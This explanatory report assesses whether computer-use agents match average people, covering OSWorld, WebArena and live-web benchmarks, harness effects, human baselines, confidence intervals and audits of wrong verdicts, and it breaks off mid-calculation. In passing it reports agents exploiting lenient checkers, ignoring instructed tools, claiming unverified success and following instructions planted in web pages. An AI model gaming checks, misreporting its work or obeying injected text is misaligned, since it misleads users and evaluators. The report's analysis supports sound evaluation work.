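# Can AI agents use a computer as well as an average person? The main evaluations and how to read them

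## What a computer-use agent does, and what "average user" could mean

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. A person types a request in ordinary words, and the model reads the screen or files and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands until it judges the task done. Because these agents can use the same windows and menus as people, they can in principle run programs that nobody has written a special connection for. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as their main attraction.

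Several models now score above the 72% that people reached on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. That 72% comes from one group of students doing mostly short tasks, and "average person" can mean quite different kinds of people, so a higher score isn't enough to show that agents use a computer better than the average person.

### The loop

The research group Epoch AI, in a review of OSWorld, gives a typical small task: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent gets a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. A run through the menus might go like this:

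1. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the desktop. The last slides are out of view, so it scrolls the slide panel to the end.
2. A new screenshot arrives, and the agent clicks the second-to-last slide.
3. It opens the Slide menu and picks Duplicate Slide.
4. The next screenshot shows the copy in place. The agent does the same with the last slide.
5. It saves the file and declares the task finished.

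The model returns a description of an action, such as a left click at a point measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. A separate program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists 17 such actions, including dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on small text. Google describes the same cycle for its own models.

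*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The agent sees an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which is only part of that state, since a screenshot does not show what is in a closed folder. The agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, the computer moves to a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

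An agent can get even the slide task wrong. According to LibreOffice's *Duplicate Slide* help page, the command inserts the copy directly after the current slide. An agent that duplicates slide A and then slide B therefore ends up with A, A, B, B, when the person may have wanted A, B, A, B. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) logs a run on a version of the task that specifies A, B, A, B. The agent needed eight steps and no mouse clicks, because Jia and colleagues had given it ready-made software functions for counting, duplicating and saving slides. Two of its attempts to duplicate a slide failed because it asked for a wrong position. It then tried other positions, inserted both copies, saved the file and stopped.

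That recovery depended on the agent checking the result of each action, which agents do not always do. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking. Its documentation suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after every step and assess it before moving on.

### The harness, and the choice between clicking and code

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model the computer's state, carries out the model's actions, and limits its steps and tools. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated personal computer, uses a fairly simple harness. It sends the model a screenshot and the history of past actions, and translates each company's action names into a common set. It also gives every model a command line, because Anthropic's tools already included one and the comparison would otherwise have been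 uneven.

An agent with access to a command line can write a few lines of Python to open a presentation file and copy its slides, instead of using the menus. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks require only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in another 30%. Few office workers would write a program to fill in the blank cells of a spreadsheet. The method may not matter to someone who only wants the finished spreadsheet, but a score earned this way is weaker evidence of how well agents would handle software that scripts can't control.

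Harness choices can change a score substantially. In 2025, Jia and colleagues ran the same models under different conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 30.2% of tasks with 15 steps and only the graphical interface, 40.1% with 50 steps, and 43.3% with 50 steps plus the software functions. At 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 more than doubled its score, from 8.3% to 20.4%, when it got the functions. These are old models, and the effect may well differ in size for current ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports gains of the same kind for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose developers redesigned the interface and kept the model fixed.

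Models in the same ranking may also use different interfaces. On OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks, every agent has 500 steps. But Claude uses its own computer-use tool while the other models write Python code that moves the mouse, according to a comparison of harnesses in *EnvOS* (2026). Some entrants combine several models. The website for the original *OSWorld* has a separate category for these frameworks, in which one model often plans and another finds the right spot on the screen. It is safest to treat any score as the result of a model and its harness together.

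### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Aggarwal and colleagues describe each computer-use task as having three parts: a starting state, an instruction and a checker. For the slides, the starting state is the virtual machine with the presentation open, and the instruction is the one-line request. The checker determines whether the agent did the task. It is often a script that fetches the finished file and compares it with the expected result, though some benchmarks use another language model or a human judge.

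OSWorld's checkers test only the final state of the machine. An agent that makes mistakes and fixes them gets the same score as one that makes none, whether it runs a script or clicks through the task. The checkers also test only the conditions their author thought to include. Epoch AI found a task in which the user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit". The checker accepts any reduction, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass.

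The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. Long tasks often also have a partial score, which is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. The two can differ widely. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task, according to Epoch AI. If all checkpoints carried equal weight and an agent met 26 of 27 on every task, its partial score would be 96% and its success rate would be zero.

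To compare an agent with people, a benchmark also needs a human baseline, which is the result people obtained on the same tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the model's. The same list works for computer use with little change. It is fairly demanding, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing benchmarks for general AI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

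### Four kinds of "average user"

Xie and colleagues describe their participants as computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. They are a sensible group for finding out how hard a task is for a capable newcomer, but a poor match for most of what people mean by an average computer user, which could be any of the following.

"Average user" could mean **an adult picked at random**. Some adults rarely use a computer, and surveys find that adults' digital skills vary widely. Many would fail the slide task because they do not know the command exists.

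**A person who uses a computer every day at work** is fluent in a handful of programs and slow in the rest. Someone who makes slides in PowerPoint each week would probably manage in Impress after some looking around. Epoch AI suspects that many of the long human completion times on OSWorld come from people learning unfamiliar software as they worked.

"Average user" could mean **a skilled user of the program at hand**, and that skill includes knowing what a request probably means. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed over whether an instruction to "align" a text box meant the box or the words inside it. They noticed that the better a person knew the conventions for slides, images or code, the less often the instructions seemed hopelessly ambiguous.

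The "average user" could mean **a paid professional in the field**, such as an accountant or a designer, who has to produce work that a client will accept. Using the software is only part of that job.

An agent can match one of these groups and lose to another because the groups have different strengths. A model has a great advantage over the random adult because it has learned from manuals and help forums for nearly every common program. That advantage mostly disappears against the skilled user, where the result depends on whether the agent clicks accurately, works at a reasonable speed and can tell when a result looks wrong. The comparison with the professional depends largely on judgment, such as choosing the right argument for a presentation, and knowing every menu in Impress helps little with that.

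The four groups also can't be ranked from least to most skilled. Many good accountants are clumsy with presentation software. An agent might make better slides than an accountant and keep better books than a slide designer, but still be worse than each of them at their own job.

Published definitions of general AI also use different comparison groups, usually with little argument for the choice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which use percentiles of "skilled adults", with the 50th for a competent system and the 90th for an expert one. The median skilled adult is harder to match than the median adult because the comparison leaves out everyone who lacks the skill.

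Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, set an even higher standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026). He wrote that general AI would be "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that a person can do "with a computer", and that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" met that standard.

One of his trials shows how much that "almost" depends on the word "experts". He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. Very few adults could have made it, so if Mollick had written "most adults" instead of "most human experts", the result of this trial would almost certainly have been a clear yes. Judged as an expert's work, though, the website had real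 faults. The first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game, and some of its readings of the poems were confident but ignored what Auden had said about them.

### Finishing a task and holding a job

Mollick's definition also leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one of many tasks in them. Benchmarks have similar exclusions and often leave out more. Epoch AI describes the typical OSWorld task as "a sub-part of a larger activity". Before the agent sees the slides, somebody has already found the right file, opened it and decided that the last two slides need copies.

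Much of the work in a job is making those earlier decisions. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for delegated work, treats the screen as only one of the ways an agent acts. The agent also has to find out what it is allowed to change, what depends on the things it changes, and where its responsibility ends. Some of those dependencies don't appear on the screen, such as a colleague's printed handout that refers to the slides by number.

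Things also change during a task. In most benchmarks, only the agent's own actions change the computer, but *EnvOS* introduces other changes partway through its tasks to measure their effect. A human assistant who is unsure can ask a question. The original OSWorld gave agents no action for this, but OSWorld 2.0 adds a simulated user they can consult. The data company Snorkel AI compares consulting this user to how a new hire would behave.

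The job also includes checking one's own work. The model corrected the Auden site in minutes once Mollick had pointed out what was wrong, but it had noticed none of the problems itself. If an employer has to find every fault, they are still doing a good part of the job.

A high success rate does not show that people can leave an agent unsupervised. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds on a web page or in an image, even when they conflict with the user's request. It advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

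Mollick faced the question of trust when he told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model proposed a service that would alert equipment sellers to upcoming public projects, and built its first issues from the agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had given him the plan, but he stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything of quality. He said he would also have questioned a human who made him the same promise, and guessed that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week.

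## OSWorld: the desktop test on which agents passed the human score

Most claims that agents now use a computer as well as people rest on OSWorld. When Xie and colleagues published it in April 2024, the best model they tested completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. By August 2026, the best single models completed about 86%. That lead is too large to be due to chance. But it is unclear how far ahead of people the agents are, because the human figure comes from one study in 2024, the tasks have changed a good deal since then, and nobody seems to have published a test of people on the new version.

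### The tasks

Nine computer science students, all co-authors, built the 369 tasks in a little over three months, working about 1,800 hours. They looked for ideas in sources of software help such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, WikiHow, official manuals and TikTok tutorials, and used views and votes to judge which were worth including. They also took 84 tasks from older benchmarks. Few help pages cover using several programs together, so the students made up many of the 101 tasks that involve more than one program.

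Most of the requests are small. Epoch AI cites the example of filling an image's background with green without changing the object in front. A few are much longer, like grading a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet.

OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The programs are mostly free: LibreOffice for documents, spreadsheets and slides, GIMP for images, Thunderbird for email and VLC for video, plus the Chrome browser and the code editor VS Code. Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu because the licences for Windows and macOS make them awkward to use in a public benchmark. By their figures, Linux had about 3% of the desktop market in 2023. Epoch AI doubts that using Linux distorts the agents' scores much. If anything, it expects the scores to understate what agents can do, since developers may train more on popular software. The choice is probably a bigger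 handicap for people, because even someone who has used Photoshop for years has to hunt through GIMP's menus.

Xie and colleagues wrote 134 functions to check the final state of the machine. These can compare finished files with reference copies or read a program's settings or stored data, for example to see whether Amazon's cookies are gone from Chrome. If the right answer changes over time, such as a scientist's citation count, a script looks up the current value during scoring.

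Thirty of the tasks are impossible on purpose. They require features that a program has dropped or never had, and the students found them in real users' questions. GIMP has the most, with 10 out of 26. An agent passes an impossible task by outputting FAIL.

As a result, an agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored when Xie and colleagues tested them in 2024. They noticed that some models gave up very readily. This effect matters much less at today's scores.

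### The people behind the 72.36%

The human score comes from computer science students who were new to both the tasks and the programs. Xie and colleagues recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. Their description of the study does not give the number of students.

In the published results, people scored 75.0% on operating system tasks, 71.8% on office software, 70.5% on everyday programs like the browser, 73.5% on GIMP and VS Code, and 73.3% on tasks that span several programs. Multiplying each percentage by the number of tasks in its group gives whole numbers that add up to 267 out of 369, so the human baseline almost certainly consists of one result per task.

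The median task took people 112 seconds, and many took 15 minutes or more. For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran the same kind of study on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses only websites. The median there was 35 seconds, and people succeeded 88% of the time.

People did much worse on the slow tasks. The percentages imply that they completed 90 of the 106 tasks that took up to a minute, 120 of the 148 that took one to three minutes, and only 57 of the 115 that took longer. More than half of their 102 failures were in the slowest group. This doesn't quite show that long tasks are hard, because the times came from people, and a student who got stuck on a simple task would have pushed it into the slow group.

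Xie and colleagues don't break down the human errors, though they mention that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work such as copying and pasting. Epoch AI assumes the failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, broken tasks and people who weren't motivated enough to complete the harder ones.

Many later accounts omit that the people who set the human score were new to the software. The blog post *Behavior Best-of-N achieves near human performance*, for instance, attributes the score to "a skilled human". Regular users of LibreOffice and GIMP would surely have done better.

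### From 12% to 86%

The best result in the original paper came from GPT-4, which worked from a text description of what was on the screen. Models that had only screenshots, as a person does, reached 5.8% at most. The most common problem was clicking in the wrong place, which happened in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures by agents using GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Scores also varied widely by application. GPT-4 completed 26.5% of the tasks in GIMP and VS Code but only 3.6% of those in office software, although people did about as well in office software as anywhere else.

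By late 2024 the top score was around 20%, according to Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-use agents. In the summer of 2025 an agent called CoACT-1, which could write code as well as click, reached 60.8%. The best single model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%.

The first claim that an agent had passed the human score came in October 2025, when AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported 76.26% for an agent called OSAgent and described the result as "superhuman". The result warrants caution because the company says it trained the agent partly on OSWorld tasks, so the score may say little about how the agent would do on tasks it had not practised. The company also gives the result as 274.52 out of 360, which must include partial credit because a count of completed tasks would be a whole number. The result is missing from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified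 Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the results that the benchmark's makers have verified.

In December 2025 Simular announced that its Agent S had scored 72.6% and was the first to pass the human score. In the press release, Simular used the phrase "human-like reliability". The lead over people was 0.24 points, less than the 0.27 points that one of the 369 tasks is worth. Agent S also made ten attempts at each task, and a selection step picked the best one, an advantage the students apparently did not have. According to Yutori, an earlier version of the agent, built on GPT-5, averaged 62.6% with one attempt and scored 69.9% with the best of ten.

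Large single models passed the human score soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% at its release, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4*. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 75.0%, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%", and cites the 2024 paper for the human score in a footnote.

In the same announcement, OpenAI raised its reported score for an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0%, because a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. That 9.3-point gain is more than three times GPT-5.4's lead over people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) similarly reports that the company fixed a bug in its zoom tool, let Claude Mythos Preview write more at each turn, and then found that it had been underreporting the model's score. The corrected figure was 85.4%, up from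 79.6% according to the leaderboard at Steel.dev.

Scores kept rising through 2026. Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, reached 80.4% in April. In June Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, had a verified score of 86.0% in August. Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, as reported by its developer, Alibaba. The highest verified result in Yutori's copy is 90.2%, for an agent from Intelligence Indeed that can also act by writing code. NVIDIA researchers Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) write in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that leading agents exceed 85% and surpass the human baseline.

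Part of the rise since 2024 comes from higher step limits. Xie and colleagues limited agents to 15 steps, while most current entries allow 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But even with 15 steps, it completed about three and a half times as many tasks as the best model in the original paper.

### Which leads are larger than chance

A test with 369 tasks is a sample of the things people do on a desktop. Had the students received a different 369 tasks of the same kind, they would have scored a bit higher or lower. The usual measure of this is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For the students:

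- *p* = 267/369 = 0.7236
- standard error = √(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369) ≈ 0.0233, or 2.3 points
- 95% interval = 72.4% ± 1.96 × 2.33 points, or about ± 4.6 points

The interval runs from 67.8% to 76.9%. Every claim to have passed people up to and including GPT-5.4's falls inside it.

The agents' scores have sampling error too. The standard error of a lead is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. The table gives it for six results, assuming each agent made one run through 361 tasks, or 360 for AGI, Inc.

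| Date | System | Reported by | Score | Lead over people, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OSAgent | AGI, Inc. | 76.3% | 3.9 | −2.4 to 10.2 |
| December 2025 | Agent S, best of ten | Simular | 72.6% | 0.2 | −6.2 to 6.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.0% | 2.6 | −3.7 to 9.0 |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | Yutori | 80.4% | 8.0 | 1.9 to 14.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 85.0% | 12.6 | 6.8 to 18.5 |
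| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yutori | 86.0% | 13.6 | 7.8 to 19.4 |

An agent needs to score about 79%, a little over 6 points above the students, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for its lead. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 was almost exactly at that threshold, with 78.7% in a comparison by R&D World (2026). The three claims in the top rows were premature, because the results showed only that agents were roughly level with the students.

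The calculation is rough in two ways, which have opposite effects. It treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. If people and agents do the same tasks, one can compare them task by task, and smaller leads may turn out to be real. But the calculation also ignores differences between people. Each student presumably did many of the tasks, and another group of students might have done noticeably better or worse, so the true uncertainty about human performance is larger than 4.6 points.

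Fable 5's result is the strongest evidence for parity. Its lead over the human score is more than twice what chance would easily produce. In the verified run it had one attempt per task, no separate tool for running code and no text description of the screen. Anthropic's 85.0% for the same underlying model is an average over five runs, so a lucky run doesn't explain the lead. The evidence also doesn't depend on a single company, since Yutori lists models from Meta and H Company above 80%. The human participants were computer science students, who are probably better than most adults at finding their way around a new program, so an adult picked at random would most likely have scored below 72%. Agents probably now do better than the average person on short tasks in software that the person has not used before.

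### New agents, old baseline

This argument is weaker because the agents and the students took slightly different tests. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, replaced the original tasks with a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how roughly ten people spent about two months dealing with more than 300 reported problems.

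Some tasks had problems because websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Others had faulty setups. In one, the script that placed the cursor on the ninth line of a document sometimes ran before LibreOffice had finished loading. Many checkers were also too strict. For example, a request to double-space the first two paragraphs doesn't specify what to do with the blank line between them, but the checker had accepted only one answer. The students who built the benchmark had also marked some possible tasks as impossible. In one case, they had not considered that an agent could customise the background of VS Code by installing an extension.

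XLANG Lab says that, to keep scores comparable, it mostly changed the checkers and reworded instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI describes a more extensive revision that changed most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and says that another 10% or so of the instructions have changed since. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Even by XLANG Lab's account, the test is different enough that the OSWorld website tells developers to compare their results only with other new results.

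No one has remeasured the human baseline on the repaired version. Its announcement uses the "~72% from our original study" to calculate that the best agent had reached 84.4% of human capability. OpenAI's footnote also relies on that study. The closest thing to a new human measurement is *OSWorld-Human*, which records a sequence of human actions for each of the 369 tasks. But it came out in June 2025, a month before the repair, and was meant to show how efficiently the tasks can be done.

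People would probably score higher on the repaired tasks, since most of the repairs removed unfair reasons to fail. To match Fable 5's 86%, they would have to complete 318 of the 369 tasks, 51 more than in 2024, so the repairs would have to turn half of their failures into successes. That seems like a lot, especially since so many of the failures were on slow tasks, where the likely cause is unfamiliar software. But if people scored 80% today, Fable 5's lead would shrink from almost 14 points to 6, only slightly more than chance could explain.

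Much of the feedback on these problems came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A developer has much more reason to report a checker that wrongly fails its model than one that wrongly passes it, so the repair may have raised agents' scores somewhat more than it would raise people's. Measuring the difference would require a new human study.

Developers may also leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, which is why many results cover 361 tasks. This makes little difference to the comparison with the students, whose score on the remaining tasks was between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how they did on those eight.

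### Scripts, guesses and broken tasks

Agents can also complete many OSWorld tasks with little use of windows and menus, so a score doesn't measure that skill alone. According to Epoch AI, 15% of tasks need only a terminal (force-quitting a frozen program, for example), and another 30% can largely be scripted. These figures come from one reviewer who went through every task and a second who checked a random selection.

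Agents do take these shortcuts. Epoch AI found that agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than those without one, and that some agents without the tool used code anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for a task that involved collecting contact details in a spreadsheet. So Fable 5 could, in principle, have scripted some of its tasks even though it had no code tool. Sometimes the shortcut goes against the request. In 2024, Xie and colleagues saw an agent cut a video from the command line, although it was told to use GIMP.

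But scripts can't account for the whole score. Even if Fable 5 passed all of the 45% of tasks that are open to scripting, it would still have to pass about 75% of the rest, which need a mouse, to reach 86% overall ((86 − 45) / 55 ≈ 0.75). That is slightly above the students' average on all tasks.

Vague instructions are harder to allow for. Epoch AI was surprised by how often the hardest part of a task was working out what the request meant. In the task about aligning a text box, the meaning of "align" is unclear, and on one slide where two boxes are grouped, so is whether the request covers one box or both. This is realistic, since people often give vague instructions, but interpreting them is a different skill from operating the software. The ambiguity may also favour agents trained on similar tasks, because they can learn which interpretation the checkers tend to accept, while the students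 had to guess.

The share of ambiguous tasks could be higher than the 28% maximum that Epoch AI suggests based on people completing the other 72%. Students could have completed some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly, so 28% is only the maximum share of tasks they failed because of ambiguity.

After the repair, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. In one, the expected answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user requests rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the request doesn't mention. A third refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. In other tasks, the user only asks a question, such as what to do about a browser that keeps opening an unwanted page, but the checker requires the agent to fix the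 problem. Separately, about 10% of tasks depend on live websites and can become harder or impossible when the sites change.

Errors like these make the top of the ranking hard to interpret. If 10% of the tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 90%, and Intelligence Indeed's agent is already at 90.2%. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because some of the faulty checkers are too lenient and XLANG Lab has kept fixing tasks. Still, an agent at 86% may be failing mostly on tasks where the test is at fault. The next few points could come from better computer use or from learning the checkers' errors, such as the Boston checker's requirement that the answer be noon.

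## Web tasks, and how often the checker is wrong

The evidence that agents match people is weaker for browser tasks than for desktop tasks. GPT-5.4, which beat the human score on OSWorld, completed 67.3% of the tasks on a repaired version of WebArena, a test of browser use. People scored 78% on the original version. Agents score above 90% on some tests that use live websites, but those scores depend heavily on who judges them, and there are no human scores to compare them with. Checker errors also affect all of these scores. Two audits from 2026 suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of recorded failures are not the agent's fault.

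### Copies of websites: WebArena

Researchers can test a web agent on copies of websites or on the real ones. A copy stays the same from one run to the next, and researchers can check its database with a script afterwards to see what the agent did. Real sites are far more varied, but they change all the time and some block automated visitors.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used working copies of websites in *WebArena*. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and built versions of the four kinds of site that stood out: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. They added a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with different details filled in. In one task, the agent must find out when the user last bought shampoo. In another, it must post a question about whether you need a car in New York.

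If a task requires changing something on the site, a script checks the site for the change. If the task is to answer a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the answer must be identical to the stored one, contain certain words, or be classified by GPT-4 as having the same meaning.

For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 133 tasks (78.24%), averaging 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance instead of a travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%.

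People did better in the smaller study that Xie and colleagues ran for OSWorld, scoring 88% on 100 WebArena tasks. The difference of almost 10 points (95% interval about 1 to 19) is slightly more than chance would easily produce. One group may have been more careful, or the grading may have differed. Either way, a human baseline from one small group can be off by several points, and most benchmarks have only one baseline.

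### Live websites: WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 real sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the 643 tasks, and people checked them. One task is to find the closest place to zip code 90038 to pick up an iPad cover.

Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable answer, so a script can't grade the rest. To grade the runs, He and colleagues showed GPT-4V the screenshots and the agent's answer and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 runs, its verdicts matched people's 85.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. When three models each served as both agent and judge, every judge gave its highest score to the agent built on the same model.

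By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that agents were that good. They built a deliberately crude agent that did nothing but search Google, open a result and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

They then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They started from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from 2023, and found that 47% of the 650 tasks they examined were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They left out vague tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. Leaving out those sites favours agents in any comparison with people, who can usually get past a CAPTCHA. The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample from the new test.

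Six agents attempted the 300 tasks, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. They included Browser Use, whose developers had reported one of the scores near 90% on WebVoyager. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored highest of the four, so the three newer agents showed no improvement over it.

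Lenient judging explains part of the drop from about 90% to 30%, but the new tasks are also harder and the agents couldn't use a search engine. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge often relied on an agent's final message even when it described things that had not happened. On the new runs, this method matched human verdicts only 74% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge. Their own method, WebJudge, has a model list the task's requirements, pick out the relevant screenshots and ignore the final message. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it matched human verdicts 86% of the time, and its success rates differed from the human-judged rates by 3.8 percentage points on average.

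### Where the scores stand in 2026

Several teams have repaired WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, describes corrections to 71 tasks with wrong labels. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a separate repair called WebArena-Verified contains audited tasks and reference answers and replaces the original checkers with deterministic ones. Tasks can also become unusable, even though they run on fixed copies of websites. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because its authors could no longer download the Wikipedia copy needed for the other 23.

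OpenAI reported the 67.3% for GPT-5.4, on WebArena-Verified. That is 11 points below the students' score, and the repairs would probably raise a human score too. Newer models may well have closed the gap. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor with 300 tasks on 20 hosted applications. About a quarter of the tasks require listening to audio or watching video. The best agents, built on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks.

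Scores on the live sites are much higher and much harder to compare. For WebVoyager, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives about 85–90% for several current agents, counting only tasks that are still possible. On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, while a table in *HyWe* (2026) gives 74.7% for the newer GPT-5.5. The 18-point gap probably comes from the harness or the judge, since the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at browsing. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking lists an entry from Browser Use first, at 97.0%, but warns that this score and OpenAI's used different judges. An independent leaderboard would help, but Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page says the group has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

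Even an accurate score of 97% would not show whether agents browse as well as people. An annotator completed each Online-Mind2Web task to count the steps, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an ordinary person would succeed.

### Failures that were not failures

The most direct way to test a checker is to look at what the agent did. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images), WorkArena (which uses the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (which asks questions about the open web).

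Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. Those runs included all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. A majority vote settled disputes. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues used the label the models had agreed on.

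They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The table's intervals for individual benchmarks are calculated here from their counts.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
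| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

One WebArena task asked an agent to find which of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected its answer. Other tasks are broken. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, problems with the live web broke tasks. An agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

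Most failures were genuine. The most common cause of genuine failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. For example, a WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

Reviewers found no wrong verdicts in the 24 WorkArena runs, probably in part because its checkers look up specific records and fields. But with so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The overall error rate also depends partly on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong.

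A second audit suggests a lower rate of wrong verdicts for WebArena. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset under four conditions and had people review every failure. The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 failures (10%), which raised the score in the best condition from 30.9% to 38.2%. Both scores are far below GPT-5.4's 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, at least partly because Gan and colleagues allowed at most 25 actions. The harness and test version therefore affect the score much more here than the wrong verdicts do.

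### What a correction does to the OSWorld score

Claude Fable 5's verified score on OSWorld is 86%. If 17.5% of its failures were wrong verdicts, as in the audit, the correction would be:

- recorded failures: 100 − 86 = 14 points
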